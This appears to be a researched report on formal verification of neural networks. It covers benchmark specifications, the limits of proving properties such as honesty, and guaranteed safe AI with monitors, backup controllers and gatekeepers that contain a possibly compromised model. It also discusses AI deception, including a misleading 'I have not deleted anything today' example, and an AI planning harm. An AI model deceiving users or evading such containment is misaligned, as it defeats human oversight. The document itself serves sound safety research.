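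Writing this property took knowledge of aviation, of the networks' inputs and scaling, and of logic. The choice of ranges also determines how useful a proof is. At these speeds the two aircraft approach each other at more than 1,900 feet per second, so at the same altitude they would be less than a second from collision. The box covers only about one forty-millionth of the networks' full input range. A proof of property 3 does not cover the same two aircraft five miles apart, when they would still have time to turn.

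All 45 networks have the same inputs and outputs, so one property file works for any of them. The competition gets 186 instances from ten files.

### A maintenance estimator

Collins Aerospace proposed a benchmark of three networks that estimate how much longer an aircraft component, such as a bearing or a pump, will last. The inputs are sensor readings from several moments during flight. Ladner and colleagues describe three kinds of property:

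- **Robustness:** errors of 5 to 40% in 2 to 16 of the inputs should not change the estimate much.
- **Monotonicity:** shifting readings by 5 to 20% in a given direction should not move the estimate the wrong way.
- **If-then:** when the readings lie in certain ranges, the estimate should lie in an expected range.

A script writes the robustness and monotonicity properties around randomly chosen test points, so writing a thousand takes hardly more work than writing ten. For monotonicity, someone still has to specify which direction is wrong, for example that stronger vibration should never lengthen the estimated life. The if-then properties need more expertise, because whoever writes them has to know how long a component with the specified readings should last.

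The script's version of monotonicity is also weaker than the everyday meaning. It compares other inputs with one fixed point x0, whose estimate f(x0) is a known number, while full monotonicity compares every pair of inputs. For example, suppose the output of the small network with the spike from the first section should never fall when x1 rises. The output is 0 at (0, 0) and never goes below 0 for any larger x1, so the script's version holds for that point. But full monotonicity fails, because the output drops from 4.1 at (0.55, 0) to 1.12 at (0.56, 0).

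### When the format cannot express the property

To check full monotonicity, a verifier has to reason about two runs of the network at once. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) explains that version 1.0 of VNN-LIB, the competition's standard file format, could not express this because it assumed a single network with one input and one output. Researchers worked around this limit by merging two copies of a network into one file. Roy and colleagues object that the verifier then checks a different file from the one used in operation. It also cannot reuse bounds from one copy for the other.

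The LinearizeNN benchmark ran into a related limit. Its network steers an aircraft along a taxiway, and its proposers had approximated it by a set of simple linear formulas. They wanted to prove that the network's output y stays close to the right formula:

Ax + b + L ≤ y ≤ Ax + b + U,

where L and U are the permitted errors. The limits on y depend on the input x, which the proposers could not write in the old format. They therefore added a connection that carries x to the end of the network and a layer that combines it with y. In effect, the new network can output y − (Ax + b), and the specification only has to keep that number between L and U. Each linear formula needs its own added layer.

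The controller normally takes camera images as input, but the benchmark replaces the camera with a second network that generates the images from only four inputs: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. A proof covers only the images this network can generate, and somebody has to judge separately whether they resemble real camera images.

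The power-flow benchmark required a larger addition. Its networks predict how to run an electricity grid for a given demand, and the predictions should satisfy physical constraints, such as the maximum power a line can carry. In a simplified model, the power flowing between two points depends on V1·V2·sin(θ1 − θ2), where V1 and V2 are the voltages and θ1 and θ2 their phase angles. VNN-LIB has no sine function, so the proposers attached a second component that calculates how far each prediction violates the constraints, and the specification limits that number. The verifier then has to bound sines and cosines as well as ReLUs. If the added component contains a mistake, a correct proof will establish a different property from the one intended.

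The proposers chose the range of demand and the permitted violation by testing whether a simple search could easily find a counterexample. This makes a useful benchmark, but a grid operator would set the permitted violation according to how much overload the equipment can withstand. The proposers also acknowledge that their changes in demand do not exactly follow physical laws.

Properties about movement need further substitutions. For LSNC, the set of drone controllers, the α,β-CROWN team replaced the equations of motion with a small ReLU network trained to imitate them, which avoids sines and cosines. A proof of stability then applies to the system as modeled by that network. Extending the proof to the original equations would require bounding the difference between them and the network.

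VNN-LIB 2.0 removes some of these obstacles. A specification can now refer to several networks or several runs of one network, and it can constrain values inside a network. Ladner and colleagues report that all 24 regular benchmarks in 2026 had files in the new format. The extended track included 50 monotonicity properties for ACAS Xu that exist only in that format. But the language still has only addition, subtraction, multiplication and comparisons, so the power-flow networks would still need their extra component.

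The new format also requires authors to state which kind of number they mean. If they choose "real", the verifier can ignore rounding, and Roy and colleagues warn that the result may then be wrong for the network as it actually runs.

### Sentences as boxes

The safeNLP benchmark starts from a legal duty. EU law requires chatbots to disclose that they are not human when a user asks. Marco Casadio and colleagues turned this into specifications in several steps:

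1. They took sentences that ask whether the speaker is a machine from an existing dataset.
2. They produced variants of each by changing letters and words and by having a language model, Vicuna, rephrase it.
3. They converted each variant into the classifier's 30 input numbers, using the language model Sentence-BERT.
4. For each original sentence, they drew the smallest box in 30 dimensions that contains all its variants.

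The specification requires the small classifier to classify every point in the box as such a question. The competition uses 1,054 of these specifications, some of them from a second dataset about harmful medical advice. A program can generate all the specifications once the sentences have labels.

How well the box covers the ways of asking a question depends on the variants used to build it. If each of the 30 numbers varied independently and at random from one variant to the next, a new variant would fall between the lowest and highest of k earlier values with probability (k − 1)/(k + 1) in any one dimension. The probability that it would do so in all 30 dimensions is about 5% with 20 variants and 55% with 100. Real sentence data are less random than this, but a proof about the box may well miss many ways of asking the same question. The box may also include points for sentences with a different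 meaning, for which the required answer would be wrong.

Even a perfect proof would only establish that the classifier recognises the question. The law concerns what the chatbot replies.

### Where the work goes

These cases involve five tasks: choosing the property, defining the input set, encoding it, adapting the network, and checking that the formula means what its author intended. The table gives estimates of which tasks a developer has to repeat after a change.

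| Task | New property | New architecture | Retrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the property | Yes | No | No |
| Defining the input set | Yes | If the inputs change | If the set came from a model that also changed |
| Encoding the property | Yes | If the inputs, outputs or scaling change | If the scaling changes |
| Adapting the network | If the format cannot express the property | Usually | A script can repeat it |
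| Checking the meaning | Yes | Yes | Briefly |

Retraining an ACAS Xu network would therefore require little new specification work. A new generation of a frontier model would require more, because people use it for new tasks and its developer has to choose new properties for those tasks.

Writing a specification usually takes several people. Fink, Adiego and colleagues, in *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, describe a workflow that recent safety standards recommend. A safety engineer identifies what must not happen, a control engineer turns this into a concrete requirement, and an expert in formal methods writes the formula. They often have to repeat these steps several times because the three professions use different concepts and misunderstand each other.

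Engineers wanted to know whether a network controlling the fan in a cooling tower at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, could ever set it to a speed within a certain range. Verifiers check whether a property holds for all inputs, so the formal property has to state the opposite, that the fan speed is always outside the range. A proof means the network can never use those speeds, while a violation comes with an input for which it does. The engineers hoped for the result "violated", and anyone who reads it without knowing that the property was reversed will draw the wrong conclusion.

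Nobody appears to have published how many hours people spend writing specifications for neural networks. Ladner and colleagues list a computing budget for each benchmark, 147.5 hours in total, but not the time people spent writing the specifications. For ordinary software, *Leveraging LLMs for Formal Software Requirements*, by Beg, O’Donoghue and Monahan, cites an estimate that writing and maintaining formal specifications can lengthen the development cycle by up to 30%. That estimate comes from systems for which engineers could at least write down the requirements, so it is a poor guide to the work for a language model.

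### What local robustness leaves out

Local robustness needs almost none of this work, because a script fills in the same template for every photograph, using only its label and a number ε. Scripts can generate many of the competition's specifications. CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and the vision transformers contribute 200 each, and together with safeNLP they account for 1,654 of the 2,763 specifications in the 2026 regular track, or 60%.

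The template takes the label from a person and covers only almost identical pictures, so it doesn't have to define what a stop sign looks like. A classifier that answered "stop sign" to everything would be perfectly robust around every photograph of a stop sign. The template also leaves out many changes that people consider small. Moving a black-and-white edge by one pixel can turn some pixels from black to white, which is far outside a box that lets each pixel change by only one or two brightness steps.

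Researchers can replace the box with more natural changes, but this takes more work. In a benchmark on distorted handwritten digits, a second network generates slanted versions of each digit, and the verifier checks the classifier on every image this generator can produce within a certain range. As with the taxiing aircraft, the guarantee depends on how realistic the generated images are.

For more complicated outputs, even robustness has to be defined. The YOLO benchmark counts a property as proven if at least one of the network's boxes still identifies the original object with enough confidence. This may suit a benchmark, but a network in a car must also put the object in the right place and must not detect pedestrians who aren't there, and each of these requirements would be a further property.

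### "The model does not deceive its user"

To prove that a language model never deceives its users, a developer would have to specify which texts may occur as inputs and which responses, or probabilities of responses, are allowed. Deceiving someone usually means leading them to believe something false while knowing it is false. Several parts of this definition have no formula in terms of texts and probabilities.

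Whether a statement is false depends on the world. "The pharmacy is open" may be true at noon and false at midnight, even if the prompt and response are the same. A specification could include a database of facts, but the proof would then cover only those facts, and only as long as they remained correct.

The user's belief is also outside the network, and a true statement can mislead. If a model deleted a file yesterday and tells its user "I have not deleted anything today", the statement would pass a fact-check, but the user could wrongly conclude that the model has deleted nothing.

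It is also unclear what it means for a model to know that a statement is false. A developer could train a small classifier to detect lying from values inside the network, then require the classifier's score to stay low, since VNN-LIB 2.0 can refer to those values. This would specify the classifier's score precisely, but experiments would have to establish whether a low score means that the model is honest.

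"The model gives no dangerous help" fails for a different reason. A locked-out tenant and a burglar can ask how to open a lock in exactly the same words, so an input set that contains only texts cannot separate the two. A person could also split a dangerous request into harmless ones and make them in separate conversations, and every response might then satisfy the specification.

*LLM-Guided Synthesis, Testing, and Verification of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zheng, Baruah and Thompson, 2026) reports on a research meeting where these difficulties came up. Ruzica Piskac of Yale University pointed out that legal, policy and ethical considerations often make it hard to formalise a property in advance. She presented a method for investigating a decision afterwards by asking what the system would have done in slightly different circumstances. In separate work with the legal scholar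 Scott Shapiro, she translates regulations into logic and leaves abstract legal concepts as undefined symbols. A computer can then check whether a conclusion follows from the rules, but someone would still have to decide which responses a symbol such as "harmful" applies to.

The logic of following rules is easier to formalise than the meaning of the words in them. Xue (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, proposes a framework that treats instructions as rules such as "if A, then B". In such a framework, a system should not forget known facts, should apply every rule that fits, and should not add conclusions that do not follow. These requirements are precise once A and B are symbols, but if B means "the user is in danger", that meaning is still hard to formalise.

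Narrower rules about language models can have exact formulas. A developer can specify that a model never prints a particular password, or never issues a delete command without a confirmation earlier in the text, and a program can check whether a text follows either rule. Such rules may be well worth proving, but even a long list of them does not define honesty or harm. The meeting's participants therefore regarded small guardrail models, which screen the inputs or outputs of larger ones, as a realistic near-term target for verification, and the full meaning of a general-purpose model's behaviour as a grand challenge.

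### Specifications written by AI

AI systems may be able to write the specifications. They already write some for ordinary software and hardware, and Beg and colleagues surveyed the results for a workshop in October 2025.

| System | Task | Reported success |
|---|---|---|
| Req2Spec | Converting Bosch's automotive requirements into formal ones | 71% |
| SpecGen | Writing specifications for existing programs | 279 of 384 programs (73%) |
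| Laurel | Adding helper statements to proofs about programs | Over 50% |
| AssertLLM | Writing individual statements about hardware designs | 89% |
| A method using a few worked examples | Translating English into temporal logic | 94.4% |

The failure rates therefore range from about 6% to almost half, but the experiments count success differently. A tool may accept a specification that is true of a program but useless, such as "the result is a number". The systems did better on short, self-contained statements than on complete descriptions of what a program should do. In one experiment with Java programs, the output often looked right to people but failed when used in a verifier.

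The evidence is mixed. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 scored between 79% and 94% on requirements for electricity grids, under a measure that penalises both missing and incorrect items. They seemed to do better as the specifications became more complex. Both models are old, and current ones probably make fewer mistakes. None of these experiments involved specifying the behaviour of a neural network.

In Beg and colleagues' own trials, at least one author with expertise in formal methods still read every specification the language model wrote, corrected it where necessary and fed the corrections back into the prompts. Participants at the 2026 meeting also thought translating requirements into formal language was a good use for language models, but stressed that this help is not a formal guarantee.

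Taylor Johnson of Vanderbilt University told the same meeting that AI agents are most productive where a program can evaluate their work, because they can keep correcting it until it passes. This helps with AI-written proofs, since a proof checker can reject a wrong step. A computer can also catch some faults in a specification, such as a missing bracket or an empty input set. But only someone who knows what the property is for can reject a well-formed specification of the wrong thing. For example, a computer could not have determined for Katz and colleagues whether "straight ahead" should mean 3 degrees or 30.

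Small error rates also add up over many specifications. If a system gets 94.4% of specifications right and its mistakes are independent, the chance that 100 specifications are all correct is about 0.3%. At 99.9% accuracy, the chance is 90% for 100 specifications but only 37% for 1,000. Those 1,000 would contain one mistake on average, but a reviewer would have to read them all to be sure of finding it.

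## Expert arguments: can assurance by proof keep pace?

Researchers disagree about whether proofs can ever give people much confidence in the most capable AI systems. The pessimistic argument has four premises:

1. Exact verification takes exponential time in the worst case.
2. The networks that researchers have verified are tiny compared with frontier models.
3. The properties people care about most have no specification.
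4. Every new model needs new proofs, and new models arrive quickly.

If all four are true, verification will probably fall further behind with each generation of models.

### How well the premises hold

The competition results on ACAS Xu and VGG-16 show that the exponential worst case poorly predicts how hard any particular network is to verify. The worst case matters more for claims that let many inputs vary widely, such as any claim about everything a language model might do.

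Networks verified over a wide range of inputs are small, like the transformer that Gross and colleagues studied. But BEAVER computed bounds for single prompts on a model with 70 billion parameters, so size can be a serious obstacle or hardly matter, depending on the claim.

The lack of specifications is the strongest of the four premises, because faster verifiers would not provide them. No program can prove that a model is honest until someone defines honesty mathematically. This is less of a problem for testing, since a tester can judge an answer to be dishonest without a formula for dishonesty.

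Some of the evidence for rapid change comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many benchmark results into one index of AI capabilities. GPT-4 led this index for about a year, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Since Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the lead has changed 17 times, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. Globaia's online dashboard of the index showed another new leader, Claude Fable 5.2, in November 2026.

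Because the index covers all developers together, seven weeks is closer to the time before a proof about the best available model becomes a proof about the second-best one. It is not the time a developer has to verify a model, since people keep using a model after a rival overtakes it. The figure also leaves out updates to existing models and new models that never take the lead, both of which need new proofs.

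Some proofs fit easily into seven weeks. The hardest drone task that verifiers completed took 29 hours. Proving a claim about all prompts would take more than a year, because BEAVER would need centuries on one processor to check the two-token prompts alone. For such claims, the number of prompts is a far greater obstacle than the pace of releases.

The pace matters more for work that people have to do, such as choosing properties for each new use of a model.

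### Claims that proof is impossible

Some experts doubt that anyone could ever prove the safety of an artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who very much doubts that anyone could prove in advance that such a system would stay close to its initial goal. His only exception is for imaginary designs that need an infeasible amount of computation. He also warns that a proof based on current physics could become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories.

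These are intuitions rather than theorems, and the worry about physics seems weaker. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that current physical theories appear to be completely accurate in some domains, and that the specification can require the system to stay within them.

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* that no system can be safe, trusted and an AGI at once, as they define those terms. They call a system safe if it never makes a false claim, trusted if people assume that it is safe, and an AGI if it always matches or exceeds human capability. The result depends heavily on the word "always", because a system that declined to answer a few peculiar questions could fail this definition of AGI and still outperform people at almost everything else.

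### Proving something smaller than the model

The main reply to the pessimists is that people can instead prove a property of the model's output, or of a simpler device that limits what the model can do. The computation needed for the proof then depends on that output or device, which is smaller than the model.

Suppose an AI model plans how a pump should fill a village water tank. The tank starts with 500 litres and must always hold between 100 and 900. The villagers' water use varies unpredictably between 20 and 60 litres an hour. The model proposes pumping 40 litres every hour.

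A short program can check this plan by tracking lower and upper limits on the level. Each hour, the lower limit changes by 40 − 60 = −20 litres and the upper limit by 40 − 20 = +20 litres. After 20 hours the limits are 100 and 900, so the plan is safe for 20 hours. The check takes about 120 additions, subtractions and comparisons, whether the plan came from a spreadsheet or from a model with a trillion parameters. No fixed plan can pass the check for 21 hours, because the two limits move apart by 40 litres an hour whatever the pump does.

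For more complicated outputs, the model can supply a proof along with its answer, and the checker only has to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones. Dalrymple and colleagues compare finding such a proof to finding a needle in a haystack, and checking it to confirming that an object is a needle. They say a proof checker needs only a few hundred lines of human-written code, so people have to understand that code but not the model or the proof. The checker rejects the output if the proof contains an error, whether accidental or deliberate.

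The same method works for software. A model can write a program and a proof that the program meets its specification. Once the checker accepts the proof, the program can run for years without the model, and nobody has to verify it again when a better model appears.

If the model has to keep making decisions, a developer can add a small verified controller. Suppose the pump can deliver at most 60 litres an hour, and a monitor reads the water level at the start of each hour:

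- **Between 160 and 860 litres**, the AI model may choose any pumping rate. The level can fall by at most 60 litres or rise by at most 40, so it stays between 100 and 900.
- **Below 160 litres**, a backup controller runs the pump at full power. The level cannot fall, because the villagers use at most 60 litres.
- **Above 860 litres**, the backup controller turns the pump off, and the level falls by 20 to 60 litres.

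These three cases prove that the level always stays within its limits. This time the proof holds indefinitely, because the monitor takes a new reading every hour. The AI model does not appear in the proof, so a developer could replace the model every seven weeks, or every day, without redoing the proof. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), the plan for a British research programme, proposes certifying a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller together in this way.

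The proof assumes that the sensor and pump work and that the villagers never use more than 60 litres an hour. It also does not restrict most of the model's behaviour, so the model could waste electricity or pump at the noisiest time of night. More importantly, the method works because, for this specification, the pump is the only way the model can do harm. A chatbot affects the world through what people do with its answers, and a monitor cannot limit that by reading a sensor.

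Larger controllers can also take a lot of computation to check. Ammann proposes neural certificates, which are networks trained to show that a system stays safe or stable, and expects checking one to take far less computation than finding it. But checking a neural certificate still means verifying a neural network. The drone proofs that took 22 and 29 hours were checks of this kind.

### Guaranteed safe AI

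Dalrymple and 16 co-authors, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, combine these ideas into an approach they call guaranteed safe AI. It has three parts:

- **A world model** describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. For the tank, this is the arithmetic of the water level and the range of 20 to 60 litres.
- **A specification** states which effects are acceptable. For the tank, the level must stay between 100 and 900 litres.
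- **A verifier** gives a quantitative guarantee that the AI system meets the specification in the world model.

Most of the verifiers in the earlier sections lack a world model, because their specifications relate a network's outputs to its inputs. Dalrymple and colleagues want to relate outputs to their consequences. For example, if a network sets a pump to 40 litres an hour, proving that the tank never overflows requires a description of the tank.

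They grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The table gives the lowest and highest levels of each scale and one level in between.

| Part | Lowest level | A level in between | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0 to 5) | None, so the assumptions stay hidden in the training data | 3: cause-and-effect models that human experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, because the specification covers every possible world |
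| Specification (0 to 7) | None | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier (0 to 10) | No quantitative guarantee | 4: automated search for failures from outside | 10: a sound limit on the probability of failure, with a proof short enough for people to read |

Strong guarantees require a verifier at level 8 or above. The term "guarantee" covers a proof that harm cannot happen, a proven upper limit on the probability of harm, and some estimates that approach such a limit with more computation.

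The paper's examples differ greatly in difficulty. For translating a program between programming languages, the specification requires that both versions behave the same and that the new one has no security holes of certain listed kinds. The world model contains little more than the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do. A medical diagnosis system would need a model of the human body and of the environmental factors that contribute to disease.

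Nobody can predict people's behaviour precisely, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the world model list a set of possible behaviours and that the verifier cover all of them. The tank's range of 20 to 60 litres is a simple example. The model can then be correct without predicting anyone's decisions, but a wide range makes many useful plans impossible to prove safe.

A year earlier, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) had made a bolder proposal in *Provably safe systems*, arguing that provable safety is the only path that guarantees safe and controlled AGI. They distinguish between a world that turns out to be safe and one in which people are extremely confident that it is. They accept that the AI itself may be impossible to understand, but want people to require it to give a safety proof for each action it recommends. They expect advances in AI to make such proofs increasingly routine.

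Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest building physical devices with proven limits. Their early targets include computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that work only in a certain place or for a limited time. These devices would protect people from a dangerous model without requiring any proof about the model itself.

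### Can anyone model the world well enough?

The guarantee is only as reliable as the world model. If the tank leaks 80 litres an hour and the model omits the leak, the plan to pump 40 litres will leave too little water after ten hours, even though every step of the proof was correct.

Dalrymple and colleagues include a formula for this risk. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof that covers n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With hourly steps and an ε of one in a thousand, this lower bound is about 98% for a day but only 0.02% for a year. If ε is one in a million, the bound for a year is 99%. Someone has to estimate ε from experience rather than proof.

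*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that adequate world models are out of reach for the most serious threats. One of its examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool called PropCheck to prove that the lander's software would not fail because of its own bugs. The proof did not cover the landing itself, or even what would happen if a transistor failed. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk to Mars missions to software faults, so removing all of them would leave about 80% of the risk.

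Biology is harder to model than a landing. In 2022, researchers in Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a very simple cell with two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even if each were as simple as the simulated one, covering the whole body for a year would take about 10^18 times as much simulation. The data needed to start such a simulation are also missing. Dickson notes that a Google project mapped about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. He concludes that nobody will soon prove that a DNA sequence is harmless to people.

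In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar criticism and says that such a proof would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

One reader of Dickson's essay called this example a straw man because the proposal from Dalrymple and colleagues concerns a machine that cannot make certain known pathogens. That property is much easier to verify. The world model does not have to include the human body, because a program can compare each requested sequence with a list.

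But the easier proof provides less protection. If the list contains a dangerous fragment of 50 DNA letters, there are 150 fragments that differ from it by one letter and about 11,000 that differ by two. Some of these may be just as dangerous, and a completely new pathogen would not be on the list. In this case, people can have a proof of a narrow property soon or wait a long time for a proof of the property they want.

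Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection that the world is too complex and gave three answers. The first is that a world model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee accordingly. This is sound, but if the model is very uncertain, the guarantee may become too weak to be useful.

They also argue that an AI system can carry out a complicated plan to harm humanity only if it can predict the results of its actions, in which case a sufficiently accurate world model must be possible. This argument seems less convincing, because the AI's predictions may be encoded in billions of parameters that no human can audit. An AI can also cause harm by accident, without predicting anything correctly.

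Finally, they argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model merely makes them explicit. This is a good reply to anyone who prefers testing because it seems to need no assumptions, since testers have to assume that future use will resemble their tests. But a test drive on a real road includes potholes that nobody thought to put in a world model, so the two methods tend to fail in different ways.

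Dalrymple and colleagues offer bridges as a precedent. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. Better engineering theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. Dickson points out that engineers who model structures produce estimates, not guarantees. The bridge example therefore supports better theory and numerical safety targets more than it supports proof.

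It is also much harder to prove that a program can't harm the systems it interacts with than to prove that the program itself is safe from them. A developer can prove that a program never crashes and never reveals a password. To prove that it can never trigger an unknown fault in someone else's server, the developer would also need an accurate model of that server, including its undiscovered faults.

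Dickson also asks how a customer could know that a proof applies to the system they are using. A chip may contain a defect or a hidden back door. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet cannot tell which model they are using, so they would have to rely on continuous inspections, which developers may refuse. Ammann accepts this is an open problem and says users need good reason to believe a proof concerns the actual system. Confidential computing and methods for proving facts without revealing secrets may help, but she thinks they need more work at this scale.

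### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is putting some of these ideas into practice through its Safeguarded AI programme, which has a budget of £59 million, according to the programme's home page. Dalrymple set up the programme, and Nora Ammann, one of his co-authors on the 2024 paper, now directs it.

The original plan was meant to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. It was also meant to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper", a system that lets an AI's decisions take effect only after verification.

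Both aims have changed since then. ARIA had set aside £18 million for the machine-learning part of the programme, but in November 2025 it stopped that part and moved the money into software tools for proofs. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. He thought ordinary frontier models would soon have many of the necessary skills, so a dedicated team would add little.

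ARIA later cancelled the second phase of its work on physical systems such as energy networks. It had wanted to demonstrate a safer way to deploy powerful AI than a general chat service. This made most sense if developers kept the most dangerous models off the open market, a hypothesis that ARIA says rapid progress has falsified. By May 2026, Ammann also thought timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

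ARIA made these changes because frontier AI had advanced faster than the programme could build a safer way of using it and persuade people to adopt it, not because proofs had turned out to need too much computation. This supports the pessimists' point about pace, though it is evidence about institutions rather than algorithms.

The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity, where specifications are clearer and much of the world model is software. Dalrymple suggested a formally verified firewall as a first demonstration, to protect connections between power grids, water systems and other infrastructure. An American military programme called HACMS provides a precedent. Ammann says its verified components, such as the seL4 operating-system kernel, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. But the work of proving has grown steeply with system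 size, and she hopes AI will change this.

In September 2026, ARIA opened a call on its *Safeguarded AI* funding page for teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. The teams will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate group will attack each verified system. These attacks are useful for testing the assumptions behind a proof, because an attacker can ignore the team's written threat model.

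The published results are still preliminary. On its home page, ARIA highlights a project on pharmaceutical supply chains. The researchers interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models of supply processes and identified promising uses. They are now working with companies to build AI systems based on this work. The project lays groundwork for verified systems but does not yet show how large a system the new tools can handle.

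Very little of the programme concerns proofs about neural networks. Most of the work is on mathematical languages for describing systems, uncertainty and specifications. The June 2026 version of ARIA's *Funded projects* lists 22 theory projects, only one of which has neural-network verification in its title. The September version marks that project and several others as closed, which may only mean that their funding periods ended. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

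Private investors are also funding work on proofs about software. Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent* that the London start-up Sequent raised $2.2 million for an AI tool that searches for proofs that software obeys its safety rules.

### Proofs written by AI

All of these plans depend on AI systems that can find proofs. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an AI model, many with proofs in Lean. This suggests that finding difficult proofs will soon take much less human work, at least in mathematics. The count leaves out failed attempts, so it does not give a success rate. The manuscripts without Lean proofs still need a human expert to check them.

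This is very good news for verified software. People usually write programs for reasons they can explain, and a proof can often follow those reasons. Dalrymple also pointed out in the ARIA interview that it is harder to get faulty code past a proof checker than past a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case.

AI also increases the amount of software that needs proofs. Ammann cites an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote a 16,000-line set of biology programs on its own, a job estimated to take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks. If AI writes proofs ten times as fast but code a hundred times as fast, the share of software with proofs could still fall.

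The manuscripts are much weaker evidence about verifying neural networks. A better mathematician can find a short proof only if one exists, and nobody knows whether every true property of a network has a short proof. Suppose the only proof for some network divides the problem into 2^60 cases. An AI that knew which cases to use wouldn't have to search for the proof, but a checker that handled a billion cases a second would still need about 36 years to go through them.

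AI could help a great deal where shorter proofs exist. Gross and colleagues shortened their proofs by first working out by hand how the transformer computes its answers, and AI may be able to take over that work.

Trained networks may also contain parts that nobody can explain briefly. Mathematicians tend to choose theorems with short statements and some underlying structure, whereas a theorem about a frontier model has to refer to all its learned weights. If Gross and colleagues are right that such weights often have no short explanation, even a superhuman prover could produce only long proofs or weak bounds.

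The release does not address Dickson's criticism either. In 2024 he agreed that AI would probably help prove theorems, but he doubted that it would supply accurate models of biology or the initial data those models need. He expected such help only with superintelligence, if at all, which would be too late. Proofs in pure mathematics are not evidence about whether AI can supply those models and data, because pure mathematics requires no measurements.

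### What developers rely on

In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues wrote that developers checked frontier models before release through independent testing and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. OpenAI had evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release.

A developer's safety framework for 2026 is unlikely to rest on a formal proof about the model itself. A safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, has to cover how people will actually use the model. The strongest deterministic results for large language models cover one prompt at a time and responses of up to 32 tokens. A developer could include these results as evidence about particular prompts, but the rest of the argument would have to come from testing, monitoring and limits on what the model can do.

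Some industry leaders now put more weight on those limits. Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella wrote in October 2026 that people should assume a model is compromised and contain it from the start, according to The Journal's *This week's snazzy AI event in the RDS was a Glastonbury*. He recommends restricting the model's permissions, monitoring its activity, recording its decisions and always keeping a way to switch it off.

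This is close to the arrangement for the water tank, where safety depends on the monitor rather than the model. Nadella does not ask for proofs, but permission systems and off switches are ordinary software and hardware, which engineers already know how to specify and verify. Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software for similar reasons. He does not see it as a substitute for work on model safety, and he thinks a developer who offered verified tools instead of a generally capable AI could not compete.
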